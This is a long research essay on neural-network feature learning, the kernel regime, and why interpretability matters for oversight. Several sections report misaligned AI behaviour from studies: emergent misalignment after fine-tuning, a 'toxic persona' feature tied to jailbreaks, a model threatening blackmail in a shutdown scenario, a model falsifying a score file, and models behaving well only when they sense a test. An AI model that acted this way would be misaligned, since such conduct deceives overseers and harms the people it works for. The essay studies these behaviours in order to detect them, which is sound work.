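The implications for larger models are less clear, partly because the comparison isn't quite fair to gradient descent. Visitors to Picbreeder kept the pictures whose variations they liked, which probably favoured networks that vary in ways people find meaningful, and the architecture had evolved along with the tidy solution. More importantly, the trained network was trained on every pixel of its one picture and never had to predict anything new, so learning the symmetry would not have reduced its error. Reusing what it has learned would help a language model much more.

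Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence of fracture in language models. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but wrongly answered 10 in all three trials when the same sum involved chickens, ducks and geese. They concede that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the internal disorder might remain, as it does in the network that draws the perfect skull. That is possible, but only examining the models' internals could settle it, and some examinations suggest otherwise. They show language models using the same grammatical features across many languages, which looks like the reuse that a fractured model should lack.

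### Does the kernel regime have features after all?

All of this complicates the claim that networks in the kernel regime can't learn features. John Wentworth pointed out in the discussion under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* that interpretability researchers often study combinations of units, so the theorem that each unit barely changes might be irrelevant.

The post's author replied that adding up units also adds up their original activations. In a network with 10,000 units, each may change by about 0.01, so a sum over 100 of them can change by 1, but the initial value of such a sum is typically about 10. Wentworth answered that researchers don't choose combinations at random. They might use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and he expected it to pick out the directions that training had changed. The author then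 conceded that some combinations, though not most, change by an amount that doesn't vanish with width.

The two-layer network with multiplier n^(−1/2) illustrates both points. In the training step worked through earlier, a random direction of length 1 changes in strength by about 0.007 at a width of 10,000. The direction with entries n^(−1/2)aᵢ also has length about 1, but its strength changes by 0.5 at any width. However, this strength is the network's output, so the changed feature we have found is the prediction itself.

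Principal component analysis would probably not have found it. At this width, the activation vector has a norm of about 71, and the training step moves it by only about 0.7, so the largest variation between inputs comes almost entirely from the random initial weights.

Wentworth also asked whether anyone had applied interpretability methods to a network in the kernel regime. Heap and colleagues' study of random transformers comes close, because a network in this regime keeps nearly the same hidden activations it had before training. Their results suggest that a sparse autoencoder trained on those activations would find directions that a person could name, and that these directions would mostly reflect the words in the input.

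St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, make a more formal case for features in the kernel regime. They propose looking at the last hidden layer as a whole by tracking the inner product h(x) · h(x′) between its activations on two inputs. They prove that, with probability 1, this inner product changes during training, even as the layer gets wider.

This is consistent with the older theorem, which concerns the same inner product divided by the width. In the two-layer example with 10,000 units, the inner product of an input's activations with themselves is about 5,000, and a training step changes it by an amount of order 1. With a million units, the inner product is about 500,000 and the change is still of order 1, so the change becomes negligible relative to the inner product as the width grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues also describe their setting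 as one in which the last hidden layer stays finite while the others become infinitely wide, and nobody disputes that activations change in a finite layer.

Their experiment is hard to square with either account. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved:

| | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change in the whole layer | 4.9 | 10.6 |
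| Largest change in a single unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |

In the kernel regime, the length of the change should settle at a constant as the width grows, and the largest change in a single unit should shrink, but both increased. This trend suggests that these networks were not yet close to the limit, so we can't tell from the table what happens there, although St-Arnaud and colleagues read the small changes in single units as agreement with the theory.

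They have a better point about Yang and Hu's word analogies, which used a linear network with one hidden layer. In that network, the kernel regime leaves the activations for any two words unrelated. With two hidden layers and ReLUs, different words have correlated activations even before training. But in a very wide network the correlation is about 0.32 for every pair of words, because the input code makes all words equally different. "Queen" is no closer to "woman" than to "river", and any useful distinction would still have to come from training.

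A network in the kernel regime has features if one counts fixed random directions, the prediction itself, or changes that are tiny compared with what was there before. Whether these should count depends on the definition of a feature, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Elhage and colleagues once suggested that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. Göring and colleagues object that nobody knows how large is sufficient. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of learned features among ten open problems for the theory of deep learning. They describe the distinction between lazy and rich training as more precise but less meaningful than the features and circuits of interpretability research, and ask how the two are connected. Part of the difficulty is that meaningful categories are hard to define mathematically. For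 example, they remark that nobody can write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels.

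## Why safety researchers focus on learned representations

Safety researchers need to find a few particular features more than they need a general definition of a feature. They would like to know whether a model represents the person it is talking to, whether it represents that the conversation is a test, and what outcome it is working towards. Training can produce all of these representations without anyone intending it, so feature learning is a cause for concern, but it also gives an overseer something to find. Both attitudes appear in the discussion under a 2022 forum post by jylin04, which recommends a textbook on the theory of wide networks partly as an aid to interpretability. One commenter refers to "the kind of representational learning AI Safety researchers like me are worried about".

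The case for concentrating on learned representations rests on four premises:

- Tests of a model's outputs don't settle what it will do on untested inputs, because that depends on what it computes internally.
- The internal variables that matter most are products of training and are absent at initialization.
- Researchers can read these variables and change them.
- A theory in which hidden activations stay fixed has nothing to say about them.

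### What tests of outputs leave open

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the requests it will receive in use. A model that failed on 0.3 percent of such requests would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all, so the developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower. But at a million requests a day, a 0.3 percent failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the tests. Functions that give the same answers on every test can behave in any way on other inputs.

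Models can generalize from their training data in surprising ways. Betley and others found in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A developer who tested this model only on questions about cars would have seen the bad car advice but missed the suggestions of crime.

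Behavioural tests did catch the problem, though they can miss others. The OpenAI team used 44 prompts on varied topics, and another model graded the answers without much difficulty. Tests also measure behaviour directly, whereas a claim about a hidden direction depends on someone's interpretation, so one could argue that developers need broader tests rather than access to hidden activations. But when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems, it scored zero on the 44 prompts, even though other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

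Broader tests are also of limited use if a model behaves well because it is being tested. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, finds evidence that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never does. The researchers examined its activations with the *Jacobian lens*, a method that lists the words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce later. Before the model had written anything, the list included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers turned off the patterns for these and similar words and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

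The scenario is contrived, as Anthropic concedes, and turning off activations may have had effects besides removing the signs that the emails were staged. Anthropic claims only that the good behaviour may have depended partly on those signs. Still, running the same scenario more often would only have produced more good results, and the reason to distrust them came from examining the model's activations.

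### Variables that nobody programmed

Sonnet 4.5 learned its patterns for "fake" and "fictional" during training; no programmer wrote them. As *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) points out, developers specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm sets the individual parameters. The paper examines the possibility that the resulting system pursues its own objective, which may differ from the training objective. A training objective that depends only on outputs can't rule this out. If someone checks every training example, "report errors" and "report errors only when someone will check" lead to the same outputs, so both get the same score.

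In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2021 forum post, John Wentworth doubts that a random network already contains anything as complicated as a dog detector. The original hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks which, if trained on their own, would reach about the accuracy of the whole network. Some people had taken this to mean that training mostly selects useful circuits that are there from the start. Wentworth's objection is that there are far too many possible functions. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 10^315,653 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of them, and even a trillion units could compute only 10^12 of these. Random units do favour simple functions, so he accepts that edge detectors may exist at initialization. A variable for "this email is staged" seems far less likely to arise by accident.

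Several readers objected that deleting some connections can make a random network useful without changing any of its weights. One cited a network that reached 65 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way. Another argued that the random network needn't be much larger than the circuit one hopes to find in it, because it contains so many subnetworks. Wentworth replied that choosing which connections to delete is itself a form of training. Until those connections are deleted, no unit responds to dogs, so gradient descent has nothing to strengthen. Researchers have decoded nameable features in random transformers, but this doesn't contradict the point, because those features mostly reflect which word is in the input.

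Wentworth proposes that the "lottery tickets" are all the functions that the linearized network can reach by changing its weights, rather than subnetworks. He makes no claim about goals in the post, but other safety researchers on the forum did. They argued that if training only picks a function that fits the data, then deceptive functions, which behave well in training and badly later, are candidates from the beginning, and each is as likely to be picked as any other candidate that fits. One of them had first used a version of this argument to argue against strong forms of the hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly.

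The fact that a random network could be trained to pursue a deceptive goal does not show that it already contains one, because the untrained network does not yet perform that computation. In the kernel regime, the initial weights, the kernel and the targets together determine the trained function, and they may strongly favour some functions that fit the training data over others. However, fitting the training data does not rule out bad behaviour on other inputs.

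Language models are trained in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text, and in *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant. Anthropic found that the kind of pattern the Jacobian lens detects exists after pretraining, but that post-training changes what these patterns contain. In one conversation, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine, apparently without realizing the danger. In the post-trained model, the lens detects "WARNING" and "dangerous" while the model is processing the user's message. In the pretrained model, the lens detects these words only once the model begins its reply, and the earlier patterns seem to describe the user.

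### A persona inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside GPT-4o when bad advice about cars made it recommend robbing banks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed some of its pretraining text, which gave them a dictionary of 2.1 million directions. They then searched the dictionary:

1. They ran the model on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much the average activation of each direction had risen.
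2. They selected 1,000 directions with large rises.
3. They *steered* the original model with each of these, which means that they added a multiple of the direction to the layer's activations at every token. They kept the multiple small enough that at most 10 percent of the answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten directions that made the answers most malicious, and looked at which texts activated them.

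The strongest of the ten features, which the team call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions, especially those that ask the model to play a role. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Steering with one of these produced factual errors, whereas steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors.

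These results suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character because its training text contains them. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the incorrect answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so gradient descent can reduce the error by strengthening that imitation, which also makes the model more likely to show the character's other habits.

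For example, suppose that a model's answers come from a helpful character 99 percent of the time and from a toxic one 1 percent of the time. The helpful character gives a particular kind of bad advice with probability 0.01 and the toxic one with probability 0.5. After a single piece of bad advice, the probability that it came from the toxic character is 34 percent. After two pieces from the same character, it is 96 percent. Gradient descent doesn't do this calculation, but it is under a similar pressure toward the toxic character. This pressure also helps explain why reinforcement learning has the same effect, even though the model sees no examples of bad advice and gets only a score for each of its own answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

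The toxic persona feature was a more sensitive indicator than the behavioural test. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the proportion that were bad. With 5 percent bad examples, the feature was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was zero. The score rose above zero only at 25 percent for subtly wrong health advice and at 75 percent for insecure code. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored zero on the 44 prompts. In both cases, however, the researchers already knew which of the 2.1 million directions to watch.

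The misalignment was easy to reverse. After further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced misalignment almost as much, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that the health advice mainly suppressed the broader misalignment and left more of the tendency to write insecure code in place.

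*Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed in 2025, need no dictionary. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and automatically collects activations from responses with and without the trait. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

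Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. The same vector can also be used to monitor the trait, because v · h indicates how strongly it is present. The book also describes later work that builds ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality scales, and adds them together to set several traits at once. A persona vector takes much less computation to build than a dictionary with 2.1 million entries, but someone has to think of the trait first. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary, so they didn't have to guess in advance that sarcasm would be involved.

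### Causes or correlates

A direction whose activation rises with bad behaviour may be a symptom of that behaviour rather than a cause. Steering is better evidence than correlation, but adding enough of almost any direction will disturb a model, and a model can respond to a feature it doesn't normally use, like the one in Pythia-70M that promotes plural verbs. The persona experiments partly address this problem by steering in both directions. Subtracting the toxic persona feature made the misaligned models behave better, which would be unlikely if they didn't use that feature or something closely related to it.

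However, Wang and colleagues chose their features by comparing the original model with versions that were already misaligned, so these features may describe the result of fine-tuning more than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists. It compares their effects with those of an equal number of random directions. It also checks whether the extracted directions represent a persona or merely a style of writing, which earlier studies of activations had found hard to separate. This is the right kind of control, and it supports the view that fine-tuning on bad advice uses a persona the model learned earlier.

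The Jacobian lens experiments test causation differently, by replacing one concept with another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper by Gurnee and others that Anthropic's post summarizes, defines the lens as follows. Let h be the activations of one layer at one token. To first order, a matrix of derivatives describes how a small change in h would change the final layer's activations at this token and at every later one. Averaging this matrix over token positions and 1,000 prompts gives a single matrix J for each layer. Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into words, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

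The neural tangent kernel and the Jacobian lens both come from first-order expansions, but the kernel expands an untrained network's output in terms of its weights, while the lens expands a trained network's output in terms of its hidden activations. The lens averages over prompts because a word might follow from a hidden activation h in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, and the lens is meant to identify what would make the model more likely to use the word in general.

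Each word thus gets its own direction in each layer. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the *J-space*, and they can swap two words in it while leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. They tried this on several tasks:

| Task | Swap | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silently pick a sport, then name it | Soccer → Rugby | "Soccer" becomes "rugby" |
| Give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs | Spider → Ant | 8 becomes 6 |
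| Give the capital, language, continent and currency of France | France → China | Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan |
| Name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | None; the text continues in fluent Spanish |

The swaps changed the network's output, so the J-space must do more than record decisions made elsewhere in the network. The result for France is especially convincing because the same edit gave four different correct answers, so several parts of the network must use the same representation.

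The last row points to a limitation. The model must represent the language somewhere to write Spanish, but the swap does not affect that representation. According to Anthropic, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Someone who monitors only the J-space may therefore catch a plan that takes several steps of reasoning but miss a harmful habit that is as automatic for the model as writing Spanish.

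The lens has revealed things that the model's text didn't show. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the J-space. In another test, the researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even when it responded to ordinary coding requests with unremarkable output, the J-space contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the response. An unmodified model showed nothing similar.

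The researchers also changed the J-space by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without interruption, although nobody had trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows the method works elsewhere but doesn't test the safety results. The original paper describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

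### The record of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. They find nameable directions even in transformers with random weights, so a dictionary of such directions reveals little about what a model has learned. The directions also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a direction for "scientist" that splits into separate directions for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. They ask when such a split matches the way the model organizes information and when it distorts or misses that organization. They also want proofs, or at least diagnostics, that show when an overseer can safely ignore the details an explanation leaves out. Existing tools rarely provide this assurance, which would matter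 a great deal if a model had a harmful goal that was active only on rare inputs.

Wang and colleagues judged autoencoders more favourably, based on their own experience. Theirs quickly gave them hypotheses they could test by steering, and they made faster progress with it than with simpler ways of finding directions. When they ranked the directions by activity on the fine-tuning data, without using the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100, a list short enough for someone to read through without knowing what to look for.

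But they chose a fairly easy problem, as they acknowledge. They knew beforehand that the model misbehaved, they had prompts that reliably brought out the bad behaviour, and the fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that the persona was likely to be one of the largest changes. Finding a direction that explains known misbehaviour is much easier than showing that a model has no harmful goal. The evidence supports using these tools to generate hypotheses and watch for known dangers, but not concluding that a model is safe because the tools detect no problem.

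### Two systems that pass the same tests

A kernel theory predicts a network's outputs but doesn't describe what the network has learned to represent. In the kernel regime, a network that learned to distinguish cats from dogs has practically the same hidden activations as one that memorized coin flips, so an overseer couldn't tell from the activations what either had learned. One reason Simon and colleagues want a better theory is that governments will probably have to regulate AI, and it is difficult to regulate something one can't clearly describe. They also hope that a theory of how training shapes hidden representations will support interpretability.

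Kernel theory can start from a network that has already learned features, but it then takes those features as given.

A small example shows what an overseer could find in each kind of system. Two systems, one of each kind, decide whether to report an accounting error (positive output) or hide it (negative output). Cases are placed on a line by how real they look, from obviously staged at 0 to clearly real at 4. The training examples are at positions 0, 1 and 4, with targets 1, 1 and −1, where the −1 is a labelling mistake. The overseer tests only positions 0 and 1, where both systems output 1.

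A system with fixed features can also behave badly. The first system is a kernel predictor in which the similarity between two inputs halves with each unit of distance between them. The weights that fit the three examples are 0.67, 0.81 and −1.14. In an untested, real-looking case at position 3, the examples contribute 0.08, 0.20 and −0.57. The output is −0.29, so the predictor hides the error.

The overseer can account for this output exactly. The only negative contribution comes from the example at position 4. Removing that example and refitting the other two changes the output at position 3 to 0.25. With a million training examples, the list of contributions would be long but still exact. Nobody can produce such a list for a large language model. But to find the problem, the overseer has to either think to check position 3 or notice the bad label. Inspecting the similarities wouldn't help,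 because they would be the same if all three targets were 1.

The second system has learned a feature T, which is 1 for cases up to position 2 and 0 from position 3 onwards, and its output is 2T − 1. It also fits all three training examples, so they don't reveal its error at position 3. An overseer who finds T doesn't need to think of an untested case. The overseer can run the staged case at position 0 and set T to 0 by hand, which changes the output from 1 to −1. The blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 worked the same way.

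The difference between the systems isn't always so clear. The kernel predictor might be a network with fixed random features, and some combination of them might happen to track how real a case looks. An overseer could find that combination with a probe, change it and perhaps see the output change. This works only if the concept is simple enough to read from random features, and "this email is staged" probably isn't. The second system might also spread T over many units, as the trained network that drew the skull did, and the overseer might never find it.

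With T, the system computes in one place whether a case looks real, and the result determines whether it hides the error. This makes T dangerous, but also useful to an overseer who finds it. Preventing the system from learning T would remove this particular failure, along with the overseer's easiest way of discovering it. The kernel predictor never had such a feature, and it still hides the error at position 3.

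## Whether a network that is easier to predict must learn less

A theorist can calculate what a network in the kernel regime will output after training because its features stay fixed. In October 2022, a safety researcher argued roughly that a network loses some of its ability to learn features whenever it becomes easier to predict. The argument appeared in the comments on a forum post by Jennifer Lin (jylin04). Her post recommends *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book by Dan Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin that calculates how features start to change when a network's width is finite. Roberts and Yaida joined the discussion to defend their approach.

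### The first correction to a fixed kernel

The book describes a finite network as an infinitely wide one plus a series of corrections. The leading term is the kernel predictor. The next term, which describes a kernel that changes during training, is on the order of the *depth-to-width ratio* L/n, where L is the number of layers and n is the width.

The two-unit network from the first section shows where this term comes from. On the input (1, 1), its kernel K(x, x) was 1.5 before training. One step raised a₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 and the first activation from 1 to 1.1, so the kernel is now 1.1² + 2 × 0.6², or 1.93. Most of this change is predictable at initialization from a quantity called the *differential of the NTK*, or dNTK. To compute it for a single example, take every pair of weights, multiply the second derivative of the output with respect to that pair by the gradient entries of both weights,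 and add up the results. Here the dNTK is 2. With learning rate η and error e = f(x) − y, one step changes the kernel by about

−2 η e × dNTK = −2 × 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = 0.4

which gives 1.9. The same dNTK also accounts for the 0.01 by which the linearized network underestimated the output, since ½ η² e² × dNTK = 0.01. The remaining 0.03 in the kernel comes from a further differential, which describes how the dNTK itself changes. In general there is another differential after that, and so on without end.

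In a wide network these corrections are small because many of the changes cancel. With the multiplier n^(−1/2), a training step changes each activation by about n^(−1/2), but some activations go up and others go down, so the kernel, which averages over the units, changes by about 1/n. At a width of 10,000, a typical activation changes by 0.01 and the kernel by a few ten-thousandths. In a network with L layers, the layers' contributions add up, and the kernel changes by about L/n.

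A theorist who keeps the first correction and drops the rest makes an error of order (L/n)². Ignoring constants, the sizes relative to the kernel term are:

| Example | L/n | First correction | Error from dropping the rest | Variation between random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 1,000 units | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.25 times |
| 10 layers of 100 units | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 2 times |
| 100 layers of 100 units | 1 | 100% | 100% | 9 times |

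At a ratio of 1, the dropped terms are as large as the ones the theorist kept, so the calculation is useless. The last column gives the factor by which the squared length of the last layer's activations typically varies with the random seed in a plain ReLU network before training. Each layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor close to 1, and the deviations from 1 accumulate with depth.

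The book therefore proposes an optimal ratio, beyond which a network is "overly deep". Residual connections, which let a layer add to a running list of numbers instead of replacing it, raise the optimal ratio.

Keeping only the first correction gives an explicit formula for the trained network. Lin interprets it as a regression model whose features adapt to the dataset instead of being designed by hand. Lin adds that the formula avoids an objection by Paul Christiano, another safety researcher. Christiano's objection is that a single well-tuned training step can produce the fully trained network in the kernel regime, which makes the theory look unlike real training. The corrected formula avoids this because it contains a sum over many steps.

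### The 2022 exchange

The safety researcher's first objection was that the book studies the wrong networks. Its results hold for the NTK scaling, but a wide network doesn't approach a kernel under μP, which keeps every layer learning features at any width. On this view, the theory mostly measures how much damage a bad scaling does as a network gets wider. The researcher's second comment was that the theory predicts best near the kernel limit, where a network does the least of the learning that safety researchers worry about. The researcher said it becomes more accurate only in proportion to "how much I'm crippling its learning capabilities".

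Roberts and Yaida agreed that, in the NTK scaling, a smaller depth-to-width ratio makes the theory more accurate and also reduces feature learning. But the error falls faster than feature learning does. If the ratio drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the features move a tenth as much and the error shrinks to a hundredth of its previous size, so the phrase "in proportion" is too strong. Over a range of ratios, features move and the theory can still predict how, provided they don't move far.

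The main dispute was over whether working networks fall in this range. The researcher believed that most are far from the limit and that a useful prediction would therefore need an infeasible number of terms. Roberts and Yaida replied that many networks, from simple ones to GPT-3, perform well at ratios around 0.01 and at most 0.1, where a prediction with one correction should be fairly accurate.

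They also disagreed about what should happen as a network grows. The researcher argued that adding units ought to help, and that if it doesn't, the scaling is at fault because the earlier layers receive so little of the gradient that they eventually stop learning. Roberts and Yaida answered that more isn't always better, because deeper networks of the same width vary more from seed to seed and are harder to train, even under μP. They mentioned an information-theoretic calculation in the book that puts the best ratio of depth to width within the range the theory can handle. Their answer is a good argument against unlimited depth, but the researcher's objection was about width. The later experiment by Atanasov and colleagues supports the researcher, since test loss rose with width under the NTK scaling and fell under μP.

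According to Roberts, the NTK scaling is *weakly coupled* at small ratios, meaning that each successive correction is smaller than the one before. μP is *strongly coupled*, so the corrections don't shrink and the book's formula for the end of training no longer applies. Roberts joked that for a safety researcher, choosing μP would be "shooting yourself in the foot". This is a reason to want better tools for μP, but a weak reason to study a different kind of network if μP is what developers use.

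Their last argument was that even someone who considers the NTK scaling irrelevant in practice gains a solvable model of feature learning, which might reveal general principles. This is reasonable, since physicists learn a lot from oversimplified models. But it depends on whether features that form through small adjustments resemble those that form through large ones, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence on this.

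### Yaida's scalings between the two

Shortly afterwards, Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, connected the two scalings by a single number s, which runs from 0 for the NTK scaling to 1 for μP. The derivation requires that signals stay about the same size through all the hidden layers and that every layer contribute about equally to the kernel. The first requirement does not apply to the output layer, so the size of the output weights remains free.

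Compared with the NTK scaling, the programmer divides the initial output weights by n^(s/2) and multiplies the hidden layers' learning rates by n^s. Each hidden unit then has less influence on the output, so it has to change more to fit the same target. The initial outputs would grow with the width if s were negative, and the changes in the kernel would grow with the width if s were above 1.

The amount of feature learning depends on

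γ = L / n^(1−s)

which for s = 0 is the depth-to-width ratio. For a network with 100 layers and a width of 10,000, again ignoring constants:

| s | γ | Layers needed to keep γ the same at 16 times the width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK) | 0.01 | 1,600 |
| ¼ | 0.1 | 800 |
| ½ | 1 | 400 |
| ¾ | 10 | 200 |
| 1 (μP) | 100 | 100 |

When γ is above 1, the expansion fails and can't be used to calculate how far features move, so it doesn't follow that they move a hundred times as far.

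With a fixed number of layers, only s = 1 keeps γ from vanishing as the width grows, as expected from Yang and Hu's theorem. But a network with any smaller s also keeps learning features if its depth grows at the right rate. Roberts had used the case s = 0 to argue that a network with the NTK scaling can learn features in an infinite limit too. Under this scaling, the table shows that a network made 16 times as wide must also be made 16 times as deep to keep learning features.

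The intermediate scalings may be more interesting. In the NTK scaling, feature learning and the variation between seeds both depend on L/n, so increasing one increases the other. For s between 0 and 1, the variation still depends on L/n, but feature learning depends on the larger quantity γ. With s = ¼, the network in the table has γ = 0.1 and L/n = 0.01. Its features move ten times as much as in the NTK scaling, without a matching rise in the variation between seeds, and γ is still small enough for the expansion to be useful. Yaida describes the corresponding infinite limit as missing from the literature. In this family, a theorist can trade some accuracy for more feature learning by adjusting s as well as the shape of the network.

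Yaida derives all of this theoretically, for plain multilayer networks with smooth nonlinearities trained by gradient descent, and reports no experiments. He shows the full pattern of ever smaller corrections only for networks with one hidden layer. In an addendum, he notes that the family already appears in an appendix to Yang and Hu's paper, under the name "uniform parametrization". He leaves open which scaling works best in practice and doubts that one will be best for every problem.

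### What a small ratio reveals about a transformer

Roberts and Yaida's best evidence was that successful networks tend to have small ratios of depth to width. Dey and colleagues' later work on depth is consistent with this. The old rule of thumb for a transformer's shape corresponds to a ratio of 0.01, and the relatively deep models that still did well under CompleteP had a ratio of 0.1. But engineers choose a network's shape based on what they have found convenient to train, and they can do this without measuring the features it learns.

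Pythia-70M has 6 layers and a width of 512, so its depth-to-width ratio is about 0.012. If the table for the NTK scaling applied, its kernel would change by about 1 percent in training. Yet it learned the plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found, and it uses them to predict verbs. So a small ratio is poor evidence that a transformer has learned few features.

The mismatch could have several causes. The expansion assumes plain layers, the NTK scaling and gradient descent, whereas language models have attention and residual connections and usually train with adaptive methods. "Of order L/n" also leaves out constants that depend on the task, the learning rate and the architecture. Even in the NTK scaling, the narrower of Jacot and colleagues' networks had a ratio of only 0.008, yet its kernel grew visibly. The ratio also estimates only how far the kernel moves, not how many concepts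 the network learns, and a kernel that changes little overall can still change in the few directions that matter for the output.

This doesn't refute the claim that one correction describes such networks well. A direct test would be to train transformers of several shapes in the same scaling, measure how far their kernels move and compare the results with L/n. Neither side cited such a measurement, so the claim that the theory is accurate for GPT-3 was extrapolated from the model's shape.

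μP weakens the inference further. At s = 1, γ doesn't depend on the width at all, so two models can have the same small L/n while one is near the kernel regime and the other is far from it. Anyone who wants to infer feature learning from a model's shape must first know how its developer scaled the learning rates and initial weights.

In 2022 Roberts called the NTK scaling close to what people commonly used, though Yaida wrote in the same month that practitioners followed neither it nor μP systematically. By 2026, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* described extensive use of μP in ordinary dense models. The original objection gets stronger as μP becomes more common, because the book's expansion doesn't cover μP networks. Roberts's warning that these networks are harder to analyse also becomes more pressing as more people use them.

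However, μP networks are easier to predict in a different sense. The transfer of learning rates and the experiments that Atanasov and colleagues describe both suggest that a smaller μP network can be a good guide to a larger one. Predicting a trained network from its initial weights with pen and paper does involve a trade-off between accuracy and feature learning, but someone who can train a smaller network first may avoid it. Predicting from a smaller network is less informative for safety, though, because it doesn't explain what either network has learned.

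People's opinions of wide-network theory also depend on which branch they have in mind. The April 2026 forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracts a negative verdict and explains that much of its author's impression of infinite-width theory had come from work on the NTK and Gaussian processes.

### As many features as weights

Even if the book's formula described a language model accurately, an interpretability researcher would still have trouble using it, for a reason Lin raised in the original post. The number of "effective features" in the theory grows with the number of weights, whereas the number of hidden activations grows with the number of units.

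These features are the entries of the gradient, one per weight. The first correction lets them shift during training but doesn't reduce their number. The two-unit network has two hidden activations and six gradient entries. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has 10,000 activations and about 10 million weights, so a researcher who studied effective features instead of units would have about a thousand times as many to examine.

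Lin suggested starting with a very small model, or finding a clever way to select or combine effective features, and then looking for the inputs that activate them most, as researchers had done with the units of image classifiers. Lin also asked how the theory relates to circuits, in which some features are built from others. The formula treats all the effective features alike and has no obvious place for such a hierarchy. Lin considered the possibility that circuits are only an approximate description that emerges in large networks, in which case the question may not be well posed. Lin also proposed extending the theory to transformers to see whether it could reproduce a known circuit, such as the one for modular addition. Lin later turned to experiments on the kernels of trained networks.

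### Guarantees about chosen behaviours

Lin is also one of the twelve researchers behind the agenda for *scale-aware interpretability* (Greenspan et al., 2026). It starts from the idea that a safety researcher can seek a guarantee about one behaviour, which doesn't require a formula for the whole network or features that stay near their initial values. If such guarantees exist, they could apply to a network that has learned a great deal.

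The agenda uses ideas from *renormalization*, a set of methods in physics for replacing a detailed description with a coarser one. In a model of a magnet, for example, one can group neighbouring atoms into blocks, describe each block by a single number, and work out how the blocks affect one another. Repeating this makes some details, called relevant, more important and others, called irrelevant, less important. For many systems, physicists can show that the irrelevant details hardly affect measurements at large scales.

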